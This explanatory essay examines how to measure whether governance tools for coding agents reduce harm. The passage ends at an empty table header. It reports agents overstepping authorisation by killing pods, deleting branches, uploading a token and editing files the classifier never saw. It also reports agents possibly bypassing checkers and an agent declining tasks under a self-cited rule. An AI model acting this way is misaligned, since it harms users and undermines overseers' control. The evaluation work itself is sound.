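# Measuring whether an AI governance tool improves outcomes

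## Governance tools for coding assistants and what it means for one to work

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, edit code and commit changes to a software project's history. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. One request can lead to a handful of actions or thousands, and hardly anyone watches them all. Teams therefore add governance tools, which are anything used to keep the agent's actions within set rules. Four kinds of governance tools are common.

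A rules file is a text document in the repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that gives the agent instructions at the start of a session. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report that more than 60,000 open-source repositories have such a file. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,310 rules from 83 projects and found that most covered workflow steps and code formatting, although the developers they surveyed rated architectural constraints as highly important.

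A gate is code that checks an action or a commit and can block it whatever the model outputs. In Claude Code, a team can build one from a hook, a script that runs at a fixed point, such as just before a command runs. If the script exits with code 2, the command does not run, according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026). Codex relies on the operating system for a similar job. By default, a sandbox limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

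A permission prompt pauses the agent until a person approves the action. An automated reviewer replaces that person with a second model, which reads the proposed action and approves or denies it. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both work this way.

### Advice and enforcement

An agent can ignore a rules file, unlike the other kinds of tool. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls compliance voluntary when the agent calls the checker itself and may skip the call, and enforced when every proposed action must pass through the checker before it executes. (The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds such a checker.) In this scheme, instructions in a prompt or a rules file are not even a voluntary check. They become part of the model's input and make some actions less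 likely, but they cannot block a forbidden action if the model proposes one.

Anthropic takes the same view in its documentation, where it calls CLAUDE.md files "context, not enforced configuration". A line that says to run the code formatter after every edit depends on Claude following it, whereas a hook runs the formatter every time. For things that must never happen, the company says "an instruction is the wrong tool", because a long session, an ambiguous situation or malicious text in a file can lead the model to break a rule it usually follows.

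How often a coding assistant follows a rule varies widely. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5 complied 78.0% of the time with direct instructions and 64.2% with conditionally phrased ones. The model Qwen3-Coder-Next stayed below 1.5% however the instruction was worded.

Kaptein and colleagues conclude that voluntary compliance should not be mistaken for governance. That is right for someone who needs a guarantee, but premature for someone who wants to know whether harm goes down. Advice that an agent follows three times in four could easily prevent more damage than a gate that covers one rare command.

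Enforcement ensures that the agent cannot skip a check, but the check can still give the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands but let through roughly one in nine.

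Some actions never reach the check. Codex's reviewer judges only requests to leave the sandbox, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it. An agent that can write and run code may also write code that bypasses the checker, so Kaptein and colleagues treat full interception as an unproven assumption about the environment.

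### Activity, compliance, outcome and net benefit

When a team reports that its governance tool works, it may mean that the tool fired (activity), that the agent followed the rule (compliance), that less harm or better work resulted (outcome), or that the improvement outweighed the tool's downsides (net benefit). People often confuse these claims, but any of the first three can be true when the next is false.

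A governance tool can be active without producing compliance. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 instructions from rules files against the commits that agents made while those files were in place. The agents' software loads such files automatically, so the tool had done all it could. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Those shares are rough, because the median instruction had only three relevant commits and some of the scripts used to measure compliance were inaccurate. When the researchers inspected a sample of the scripts by hand, 71.3% faithfully tested the instruction. Some scripts were stricter than the instruction, and others passed commits that had nothing to do with it.

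A rule in a repository can produce no activity because agents may not read it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents on projects with written policies about AI contributions. The agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents followed rules files without clearly improving their results. They gave agents the same tasks with and without a rules file and counted how many solutions passed the tests. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Yet files written by a project's developers raised the success rate by only 2.4% on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21), and files written by a language model lowered it slightly. The cost of running the models rose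 by about a fifth. Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the effect sizes may have changed, but the distinction between compliance and outcome still holds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains it in medical terms, saying that proof that the agent read and followed the file establishes "treatment delivery", while the treatment's effect must be measured separately.

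The outcome measured has to be the harm the tool is meant to prevent. Passing tests would be a poor measure of a security safeguard, for instance. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly also contained vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

Finally, a tool can reduce harm and still not be worth having. Kaptein and colleagues note the extreme case of a checker that prevents all violations by blocking every task, so no work gets done. Ordinary cases are harder to judge. *AgentGuard* (2026) compared a coding agent with learned guardrails to the same agent without them. Reviewers counted 129 runs in which the guardrails prevented an abnormal action and 7 in which they introduced one. In 55 runs, the agent did not finish harmless work that it could have finished. Whether the guardrails are worth having depends on how serious each kind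 of event is and how often dangerous actions come up in a team's own work.

The sum can be negative even when a gate prevents harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose one session in 1,000 ends in a destructive command that takes eight hours to repair, and a gate prevents half of these. That saves an average of four hours per 1,000 sessions. Suppose the gate also stops a harmless command (a false block) in 100 of those sessions, and a developer spends three minutes sorting out each one. That takes five hours, so the team loses a net hour even though the gate has halved the harm. If each repair took twelve hours, the gate would save a net hour.

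Besides false blocks, governance tools can cause delays, leave tasks unfinished and add to human reviewers' workload, according to Koch (2026) in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*. Koch also warns that people will bypass a safeguard that makes their work unbearable. Anthropic's figures suggest that people already do this, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A tool that annoys its users can therefore lose the benefit it was meant to provide.

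### The effect of a tool

Outcome and net benefit are both comparisons. Each session has two possible results, $Y_1$ with the tool and $Y_0$ in the same session without it. The tool's effect on that session is the difference, $Y_1 - Y_0$. Each session happens only once, either with the tool or without it, so one of the two results, called the counterfactual, is always missing.

Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the automated reviewer, which denied 7. The number of denials does not show how many of the seven actions would have done damage, or whether a person at a permission prompt would have refused them too. Running a task again without the reviewer is of limited help, because the same agent can take a different path the second time. The second run therefore does not show what would have happened in the first run without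 the reviewer.

A team can estimate the average effect over many sessions by comparing a group that had the tool with a group that did not. This works only if the groups were alike to begin with, and they seldom are when people choose their own group. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but developers who were already producing more, or who had longer tasks to hand over, may have been keener to switch. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. But developers who keep manual approval on might do so because their work touches production systems, so the true difference could be larger or smaller than the observed one.

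Comparing a project with its own past has a similar weakness. Cai and colleagues found that compliance with a rule rose from 49.14% to 72.13% on average after developers added or changed it. In their survey, 77.78% of developers gave correcting the AI's errors as a reason for editing rules. If developers edit a rule after a period of unusually low compliance, some of the rise would probably have happened without the edit.

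Selection can even reverse the sign. Imagine 4,000 sessions, half of them risky (database migrations, say) and half routine. Without the tool, 10% of risky sessions and 1% of routine ones end in lost data. The tool cuts both rates in half. Sensible developers switch it on for 80% of the risky sessions and only 20% of the routine ones:

| Who decides | Data lost with the tool | Data lost without it |
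|---|---|---|
| The developer | 82 of 2,000 (4.1%) | 56 of 2,000 (2.8%) |
| A coin toss | 55 of 2,000 (2.75%) | 110 of 2,000 (5.5%) |

In the first row a tool that halves the damage appears to increase it, because it spent most of its time on the dangerous work. The second row gives the right answer. (The counts are expected values; real tosses would scatter around them.)

Randomly assigning sessions by coin toss makes the assignment independent of the task's risk, the developer's care, and everything else about the session, including factors that nobody recorded. The arms, or conditions being compared, therefore get about equal proportions of risky sessions and are similar in other respects. One arm can still get harder tasks by chance, but such imbalances tend to shrink as the number of sessions grows, and statistical methods can estimate how large the remaining imbalance might be. Dogfooding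 evaluations, in which builders judge a tool by using it on their own work, usually lack random assignment.

### A claim that can turn out false

"Our governance layer makes the assistant safer" is compatible with almost any evidence. To test it, a team has to name the agent and model, the tasks, the comparison, the outcome and the period. One version might read:

> Claude Code sessions running Claude Opus 5 on maintenance tasks from our four payment repositories between 1 February and 30 April 2027 will be randomly assigned to run with or without the pre-command hook, with all other settings the same. Sessions with the hook will lose data less often than sessions without it, and their share of tasks completed correctly will be no more than two percentage points lower.

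The claim specifies the agent because effects do not carry over reliably from one agent to another. *SkillGuard* (2026) tested a tool that denies any action without explicit permission, and task success dropped on Codex but stayed the same on Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The tasks matter because a tool cannot prevent a failure that could not occur in them. "No hook" is the comparison condition, which could instead be an older safeguard or, for a rules file, a neutral text of the same length as a placebo. The outcome is lost data because an observer can check for it with or without the hook, whereas "commands blocked" would be zero by definition without the hook. The limit on lost tasks accounts for some of the hook's drawbacks.

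The period is the item people most often leave out, and these products change quickly. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode and Codex's reviewer against the same attacks. In a footnote to its article on the tests, Anthropic says that OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer the week before, which could change the results.

Published findings can also take this form. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 real tasks from three repositories, with 288 runs in total. Khatri reports that how a rules file was supplied made no measurable difference to correctness, and that any true difference is probably smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. A reader can dispute this result or repeat the test with other tasks. The result also leaves room for a real effect of five points, which the claim "rules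 files don't help" would have hidden.

It helps to decide in advance what result would count against the claim that a tool works. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment on four coding agents. The day before the runs began, the researcher deposited nine hypotheses, the analysis code, and the rules for deciding each hypothesis.

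## What a tool's own logs can and cannot show

Most governance tools keep a log, and teams that want evidence usually start there. According to Anthropic's telemetry documentation, Claude Code logs each permission decision with the time, the kind of action (such as running a shell command or editing a file), whether it was accepted or rejected, and the source of the decision, such as a hook, a setting or the user. The log includes the text of a rejected command only if the team has turned on an extra option, and no field records whether the command would have done damage.

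A tool's count of its own rejections measures its activity, not the harm it prevented. If the log records 400 rejections in a month, it shows that the tool stopped 400 actions, but not that those actions were dangerous.

### From 400 blocks to 10 harms prevented

A gate might block 400 commands in a month. A developer who investigated them all might find that 40 were real hazards, such as deleting a live database or publishing a password. The other 360 might be harmless, such as deleting a temporary folder whose name happened to match a pattern on the gate's list.

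Of the 40 hazards, 20 would have gone ahead without the gate. The rest would have come to nothing, because the agent lacked the credentials to carry them out, or because they were retries that it made only after the gate had blocked its first attempt. Of the 20, other safeguards would have caught 10. The server would have refused the command, for instance, or a reviewer would have rejected the change before it reached users. That leaves 10 harms that the gate prevented:

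$$400 \times \tfrac{40}{400} \times \tfrac{20}{40} \times \tfrac{10}{20} = 10$$

The log shows only that the tool made 400 blocks. The other three numbers need evidence from elsewhere, and the estimate of harms prevented is very sensitive to them. If only 5% of the blocks were hazards, a quarter of those would have gone ahead without the block, and a quarter of those would have escaped every other check, the tool prevented about one harm. If those figures were instead 20%, three quarters and three quarters, it prevented 45.

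Even the figure of 10 holds only if the agent did not go on to cause the same harm in another way. Trębacz and colleagues report that after the seven denials by Codex's reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. But an agent could also find an equally harmful route that the gate does not check, and the log would still show a block.

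Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009), in *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, analysed more than 270,000 prescriptions and had a panel estimate what the alerts had achieved. By the panel's estimates, it took 331 alerts to prevent one injury from a medicine (an adverse drug event). The number of alerts came from the software's records, but the rest was expert judgement and rather uncertain. The estimate for hospital admissions avoided, for example, was 39, with an interquartile range of 14 to 100.

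### Two teams with identical logs

Suppose two teams each install a gate against force pushes, which are commands that overwrite a project's shared history. In March, each gate blocks 12 of them, and the two logs are identical. The first team's server accepts force pushes and nobody keeps a backup, so without the gate all 12 would have erased colleagues' work. The second team's server already rejects force pushes from anyone, so the 12 commands would have failed anyway and the gate changed nothing.

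The full text of each command would not help here, and it may not even identify the hazards. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command for clearing out old build files and rebuilding the program. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes, which is the build folder in one workspace but the source code and the project's history in another.

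Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks around hidden harm of this kind. Each has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, where only the code that the command runs is different. An automated reviewer called TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 8.8% of the twins. Its log would therefore hold as many false blocks as real catches, with nothing to tell them apart. And 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard in place, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran with no reviewer at all. (The researchers ran each task once, so the exact figures would shift on a repeat.)

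### What the log leaves out

The two force-push teams differ only in what would have happened without the tool, which a log cannot record. This is a problem even for well-described individual cases. Anthropic lists three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running containers) and had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs in progress. The article does not address whether the cluster's own access controls would have stopped these actions without auto mode.

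Wu and colleagues ran an agent with and without an approver on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an agent can easily cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. Without an approver, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With auto mode as the approver, 14.8% did, but the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. Auto mode's log could not have provided the 19.7% figure, which came from runs without auto mode. Some of the difference between the two sets of runs may be due to the software, since auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the runs without an approver used the benchmark's own software.

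A log also doesn't identify hazards that the tool failed to recognise, because it records them as ordinary approvals. Auto mode, for example, lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, the model that judges riskier actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% were file edits that never reached the classifier. Counting those edits, auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It did worst on cleanup tasks (92.9% missed), where agents that could not find the expected command edited the underlying files instead. Someone reading the log would see only a series of accepted edits.

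Calculating a catch rate requires the number of hazards that came up, as well as the number caught. A gate that caught 40 hazards has a catch rate of 80% if it missed 10, but 10% if it missed 360. A count of zero is also ambiguous. In *Every Hook Is a Scar*, Crosley describes a hook that guards against purging a website's cache. It has never fired since he installed it, because no agent has attempted a purge. He argues that each hook makes every later session safer than the one that prompted it. That may be true, but a hook would also never fire if it were broken, or if no agent was going to repeat the action it guards against.

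Finally, a tally of blocks counts false blocks as successes. Anthropic's August 2026 article says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But Anthropic reported in March that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If that rate applied at Gusto and the errors were independent, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block ($1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 0.10$), so false blocks alone could account for the Gusto figure.

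False blocks can do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. In one trial, an alert made it very hard to order a certain antibiotic for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and a count of prevented orders would have included those delays as successes. Others came off warfarin by mistake, and the researchers ended the trial early.

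### "Incidents fell after we installed it"

Records of actual incidents are closer to the outcome than a count of blocks is. But a fall in incidents after installation is still weak evidence that the tool helped, mainly because of when teams install tools and what else changes at the time.

Teams tend to install a safeguard after a bad month. Suppose incidents happen independently and average four a month. By chance alone, about one month in 20 will have eight or more. A team that installs a safeguard after such a month can expect incidents to fall by half or more the next month, even if the safeguard does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

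Models change too, often within the same quarter. In the SABER experiment, Wu and colleagues also ran the tasks with two different models and no approver. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks and the newer GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. That 33-percentage-point difference is nearly seven times the difference between using auto mode and having no approver. A team that switched models in the month it installed a gate could easily credit the gate with the new model's better behaviour.

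An incident count covers only the incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down, which can be a small fraction of the total. In medicine, *Supratherapeutic drug concentration triggers* cites an estimate that voluntary reports capture less than 5% of adverse drug events. After a new safeguard is introduced, people may report a larger share of incidents because they are watching more closely, or a smaller share because they assume the tool is handling them. If a team has ten incidents every month but the share it reports drops from 50% to 30%, its monthly count will fall from five to three.

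A software update can change how a tool's automatic logs classify the same event. According to Anthropic's documentation, older versions of Claude Code logged certain failed permission requests as rejections by the user, and versions since 2.1.216 log them as automatic decisions. The number of recorded user rejections could therefore drop on the day of an update.

Medical studies give a rough idea of how much study design matters. Bell and colleagues found that alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 studies that compared periods before and after installation (89%), but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62%). The design may not explain the whole gap, because there were few trials and they tested different alerts in different places. But only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported the real outcome, which is whether patients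 fared any better.

### Carter's 148 hooks

*Claude Code Is a Horrible Scientist* (2026) is Brian Carter's account, which he had Claude compile, of nine months running a business with Claude Code. The work included trading research and content production, with up to a dozen sessions open at once. When something went wrong, Carter tended to add a hook to prevent it from happening again, eventually accumulating 148. His main conclusion is that written instructions become less effective over time, while enforced rules do not.

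He then audited his gates against their own logs and found about 8,000 firings, none of which had caught a real problem. He removed the guards responsible. Before the audit, a dashboard would have counted those firings as interventions.

The 8,000 firings came from the guards he removed, and he gives no comparable figure for the ones he kept, so the result does not show that all 148 hooks were useless. He is also a single operator who decided for himself what counted as a true catch. Still, the result is easier to believe because it is awkward for his own argument that hooks work better than prompts. It also shows that a log can be useful when someone checks what a gate fired on instead of counting how often it fired.

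### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. That may be right, but the percentage alone is not enough to establish it, because careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user might approve 930, refusing all 10 dangerous commands and 60 harmless ones they didn't want. A careless user might also approve 930, including all 10 dangerous ones.

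In the later experiment with planted commands, the researchers could tell these users apart because they knew which command was dangerous. They also found signs of fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, according to Anthropic. However, the testers were paid to work in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code.

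The March post also gives error rates for the classifier, which works in two stages. A quick filter tends to block when in doubt, and a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags.

| Test set | Actions | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
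| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These figures are much more informative than a count of blocks because they come from actions with known labels and cover both kinds of error. But the most important miss rate, 17%, is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

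A miss rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81.0% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads, and do not regard the two figures as contradictory.

Error rates also don't show how much harm a tool prevents, because that depends on how many actions are dangerous. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, auto mode would block 83 of them and about 400 harmless actions, or 483 in total. If only 10 were dangerous, it would block about 8 of them and the same 400 or so harmless actions, or 408 in total. Dangerous actions would have fallen by 90% but blocks by only 16%, so a team watching the total would hardly notice the change.

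How to judge the 17% depends on what users would do without auto mode, which the log doesn't show. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

### What logs are good for

Logs are still the natural place to look for false blocks, because every false block leaves an entry and often annoys a user. Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often users override Codex's reviewer and which commands it flags most often. A few rules may well produce most of the benefit. In the prescribing study, the panel estimated that about 10% of alerts accounted for 60% of the adverse drug events prevented, and Weingart and colleagues recommend suppressing the low-value alerts. But a rule that guards against a rare disaster may go years without catching anything, and it may still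 be worth keeping if its false blocks do little harm.

Logs can also show exposure, meaning how often agents do what the tool is supposed to check. In OpenAI's snapshot, only about 7% of actions reached Codex's reviewer. If a team finds that its agents touch the production database twice a month, a gate on database commands can prevent at most two disasters a month, and an experiment on live work would take a very long time to detect any effect.

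After an incident, logs help people reconstruct what happened. Claude Code gives every entry that follows from one request the same identifier, so an investigator can pull out the whole sequence. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists telemetry that explains agents' behaviour as something security teams need.

Logs can also supply realistic test cases. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared cluster. Such cases are better than invented ones, but there are rarely enough of them. Trębacz and colleagues used real traffic to measure how often their reviewer approves requests (99.1%), but dangerous actions were too rare in the company's traffic to measure how often it misses them. They used synthetic cases for that, and the reviewer caught 90.3%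 of the synthetic overeager actions.

### Reviewing a random sample by hand

Koch treats logs as evidence that a control ran, and asks for separate evidence of whether it blocked the right actions. Two of the measures he wants are precision, the share of blocked actions that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful actions that the tool blocked. People can estimate both by reading random samples of the blocked and allowed actions in the log. The samples have to be random because the cases people remember are usually the dramatic ones.

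Estimating precision takes fairly little work. If reviewers read 100 of the 400 blocks in the earlier example and find 10 real hazards, the total is probably between 20 and 70. That range is wide, but it is far better than assuming all 400 were real. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes this kind of check on software that had produced 10,668 alerts about possible prescribing errors at two Boston medical centres. Reviewers compared a random sample with patients' records and found that 92% of the alerts were accurate according to the data but only 79.7% were clinically valid, so some alerts were factually correct but of no use to the doctor.

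Recall is harder to estimate, because missed hazards are scattered among many ordinary actions. If the gate allowed 50,000 actions that month and reviewers read 300 of them without finding a hazard, the true rate of missed hazards could still be as high as 1%, or 500 missed against 40 caught. To be reasonably sure that the gate missed no more than it caught, reviewers would have to read about 3,750 actions and find nothing. They can work more efficiently by reading a larger share of the risky kinds of action, such as deletions, uploads and anything involving credentials, and then weighting the results to match the full log.

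Reviewers need more than the command, as the `make clean` example shows. They should also see the user's request and the state of the files at the time, but preferably not the tool's decision, which could sway their own. Even with this context, they can judge whether an action was hazardous much more reliably than whether it would have gone ahead and escaped every other check. When a blocked action looks harmless, a team can test what would have happened by running the tool in shadow mode, where it records its decision without acting on it, and watching what the action does.

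## When the builder is also the tester

The person who built a governance tool usually also judges whether a blocked action was dangerous or a finished task was correct. In a dogfooding evaluation, builders use the tool on their own work and report how it went. Carter's account of his 148 hooks and Crosley's account of his cache hook are both examples.

Such evaluations have strengths because the tasks are ones that somebody needed done, the observation can last for months, and the person who notices a fault knows the tool well enough to trace it. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied six weeks of his own use of AI agents on a private repository that holds his job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. Three agent tools edited the repository daily under one rules file. He had also built a gate that inspects shell commands, 17 checks that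 run before a commit, and a monthly audit in which a model looks for out-of-date documentation.

Daily use exposed faults that a short test would probably have missed. The gate blocked `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, but not the same command with an extra option before `reset` (`git -C <path> reset --hard`). It also blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and made the same mistake again weeks later. A timer the builder had added to keep his laptop's copy up to date repeatedly set aside uncommitted changes and restored them while agents were working. The log contains 197 such events, some of which caused file conflicts during a session.

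A single observation is enough to establish a fault like these. If a gate lets a destructive command through once, it has a gap, no matter who was watching. But a builder who says the gate has made failures rarer is making a claim about how often they would have happened without it, which is harder to establish through dogfooding.

### One user and one repository

In *Codified Context*, Vasilopoulos (2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation in 70 days of part-time work, with Claude Code writing all the code. His background is mainly in chemistry. To keep the agent consistent, he built up about 26,000 lines of instructions: a rules file loaded in every session, descriptions of 19 specialist agents, and 34 documents that agents looked up as needed. He reports figures from 283 sessions and four case studies.

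In one case study, the document on how the program saves data came up in 74 sessions over four weeks, and the builder reported "no save-related bugs". He mentions only five later features that involved saving, so there were perhaps five real chances to introduce one. Nobody knows how many bugs there would have been without the document, since the agent could also have copied the correct pattern from the existing code.

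Another case study has the same problem. Vasilopoulos needed several rounds of trial and error to work out how to send the in-game shop's messages across the network, and the lessons went into a 126-line document. The next networked feature used the right method on the first attempt. The document may well be the reason, but by then he had also learned what such a feature needs, and there was working shop code to imitate.

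Vasilopoulos acknowledges most of this. He makes no causal claim, says he cannot separate out the effect of his own growing experience, and says the most immediate priority is to test the system with and without each of its parts. Some of his wording still implies causation, such as the statement that the network document "prevented" the agent from repeating the trial and error, but his description of the method is a better guide to what he found.

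A study of 283 sessions on one project has a sample size of one for estimating how much a tool's effect varies between projects. More sessions on the same project don't improve that estimate, so it would help to have other people test the tool, preferably people who had no part in building it and who work on different kinds of repository. A lone builder can still claim only what the evidence supports. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi says that his findings do not generalise statistically to repositories with many developers, and since his own repository is mostly notes and small scripts, even the kinds of failure may differ elsewhere.

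### Failures that turn up when someone looks

From the start of the study period, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a policy of recording every repeatable agent failure and its fix. He later compiled a ledger of 118 failures from the commit history, change logs, audit reports and his diary. The largest class was stale documentation, meaning statements that no longer matched the rest of the repository. It accounted for 48 failures, but 35 of those came from a single day, 14 October, when he ran two audits of the whole repository.

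| Kind of failure | Whole ledger | Without the audit day's 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 20 |
| Runtime or provider failure | 14 | 14 |
| Other | 14 | 14 |
| Smaller classes together | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 118 | 83 |

Without 14 October, stale documentation falls from first place to fourth. The agents had not become worse that day. A chart of recorded failures would have made a new gate look very harmful if he had installed it on the 13th, and very effective if he had installed it on the 15th.

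Even a deliberate search misses many errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested the monthly audit on a copy of the repository that contained 47 stale statements he had since corrected. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them on average. All nine audits, three with each of three models, missed twelve of the statements. The ledger also leaves out small mistakes that he corrected in conversation with the agent, and he did not measure how many failures his keyword search had missed.

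The results also depend on how long the tester can watch for repeat failures. After their fixes, 39 of the 118 failures came back in some form, 8 did not, and he marked 71 as unknown, mostly because fewer than seven days remained in the study. Counting every unknown as a success would mean 67% of fixes held (79 of 118), but only 17% held among failures with a known result (8 of 47). The lower figure may be too pessimistic, because one repeat is enough to establish a recurrence, while confirming that a fix held takes time. He also counted any later failure of the same kind as a recurrence, even if the fix was not meant to catch it.

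Testers should decide in advance how much they will inspect. They should run the same audit on the same schedule with and without the tool, and report how many sessions or files they inspected as well as how many failures they found. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi deserves credit for giving the figure without the audit day, which weakens his headline result.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

Builders also choose the categories. To check his categories, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had two models label the ledger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 extracted and labelled the incidents, and Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled them again without seeing the first labels.

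The two passes agreed on the kind of failure in 72.6% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the kind of failure, the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 22% and a kappa of 0.65. Kappa was 0.89 for the type of fix and 0.56 for whether the failure came back, which the second model judged on a random sample of 30.

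Those figures are respectable, but they measure only consistency, and two coders could both make the same mistake. To classify the kind of failure, the second model worked from summaries written by the first, so it could not correct for details the first had left out. Agreement was lowest on recurrence, for which the second model went back to the repository's history and logs. The models agreed in all 11 cases where both gave a definite answer about recurrence, and the disagreements arose where one had answered "unknown". He resolved all 49 disagreements himself, using a written codebook.

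Even a high kappa doesn't settle what should count as a failure. Under one of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's written rules, agents must stop and ask before doing non-essential work when a deadline is close. In 7 of the 30 main runs of an experiment described below, the agent cited that rule and declined the task. A builder who likes the rule could call this good behaviour, even though a user who wanted the task done would call it a failure. He left those runs out of his failure counts, which is reasonable, but another builder could have scored them either way after seeing which choice favoured the tool.

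Defining a good outcome and deciding a few borderline cases before the results arrive removes most of the builder's freedom to fit the definition to the results. It also helps to have someone who isn't involved with the tool label a sample without knowing which results came from sessions that used it.

### Rules tested on the incidents that inspired them

A builder who writes a rule after an incident can nearly always show that the rule would have prevented that incident. This is weak evidence that the rule works, because the builder is testing it on the same incident it was written to prevent.

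Each check for stale documentation removed the pattern it was written for, but each time a different pattern appeared within one to nine days. On 24 September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that must change together. The stated numbers of scripts and skills (instruction files that agents load for particular tasks) then went out of date, and he added checks for those on 3 October. References to scripts under names that no longer existed appeared next, and he fixed those on 9 October. Five days later, the audits found 38 more stale statements. The checks would have looked close to perfect if they had been tested only on past incidents.

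A fairer test uses incidents that happened after the builder wrote the rule, or that somebody else collected. Invented test cases are a weaker substitute because they may be too easy. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted 20 errors in a copy of his documentation, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of them, compared with 50% of the real ones. Many of the planted errors obviously contradicted a file listing or another document. Even the 50% may be too high, because an earlier audit by a model had already found 22 of the 47 real errors, so the answer key was weighted towards errors that models can find.

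### Replaying five failures with and without their fixes

The most useful part of the study is a replay, which reruns a past task from a saved state of the repository, with and without one safeguard. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one with only the fix added. He gave both copies the same neutral commit message so that the agent could not use the history to tell which was which. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted each task three times in each copy, for 30 runs in all.

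| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
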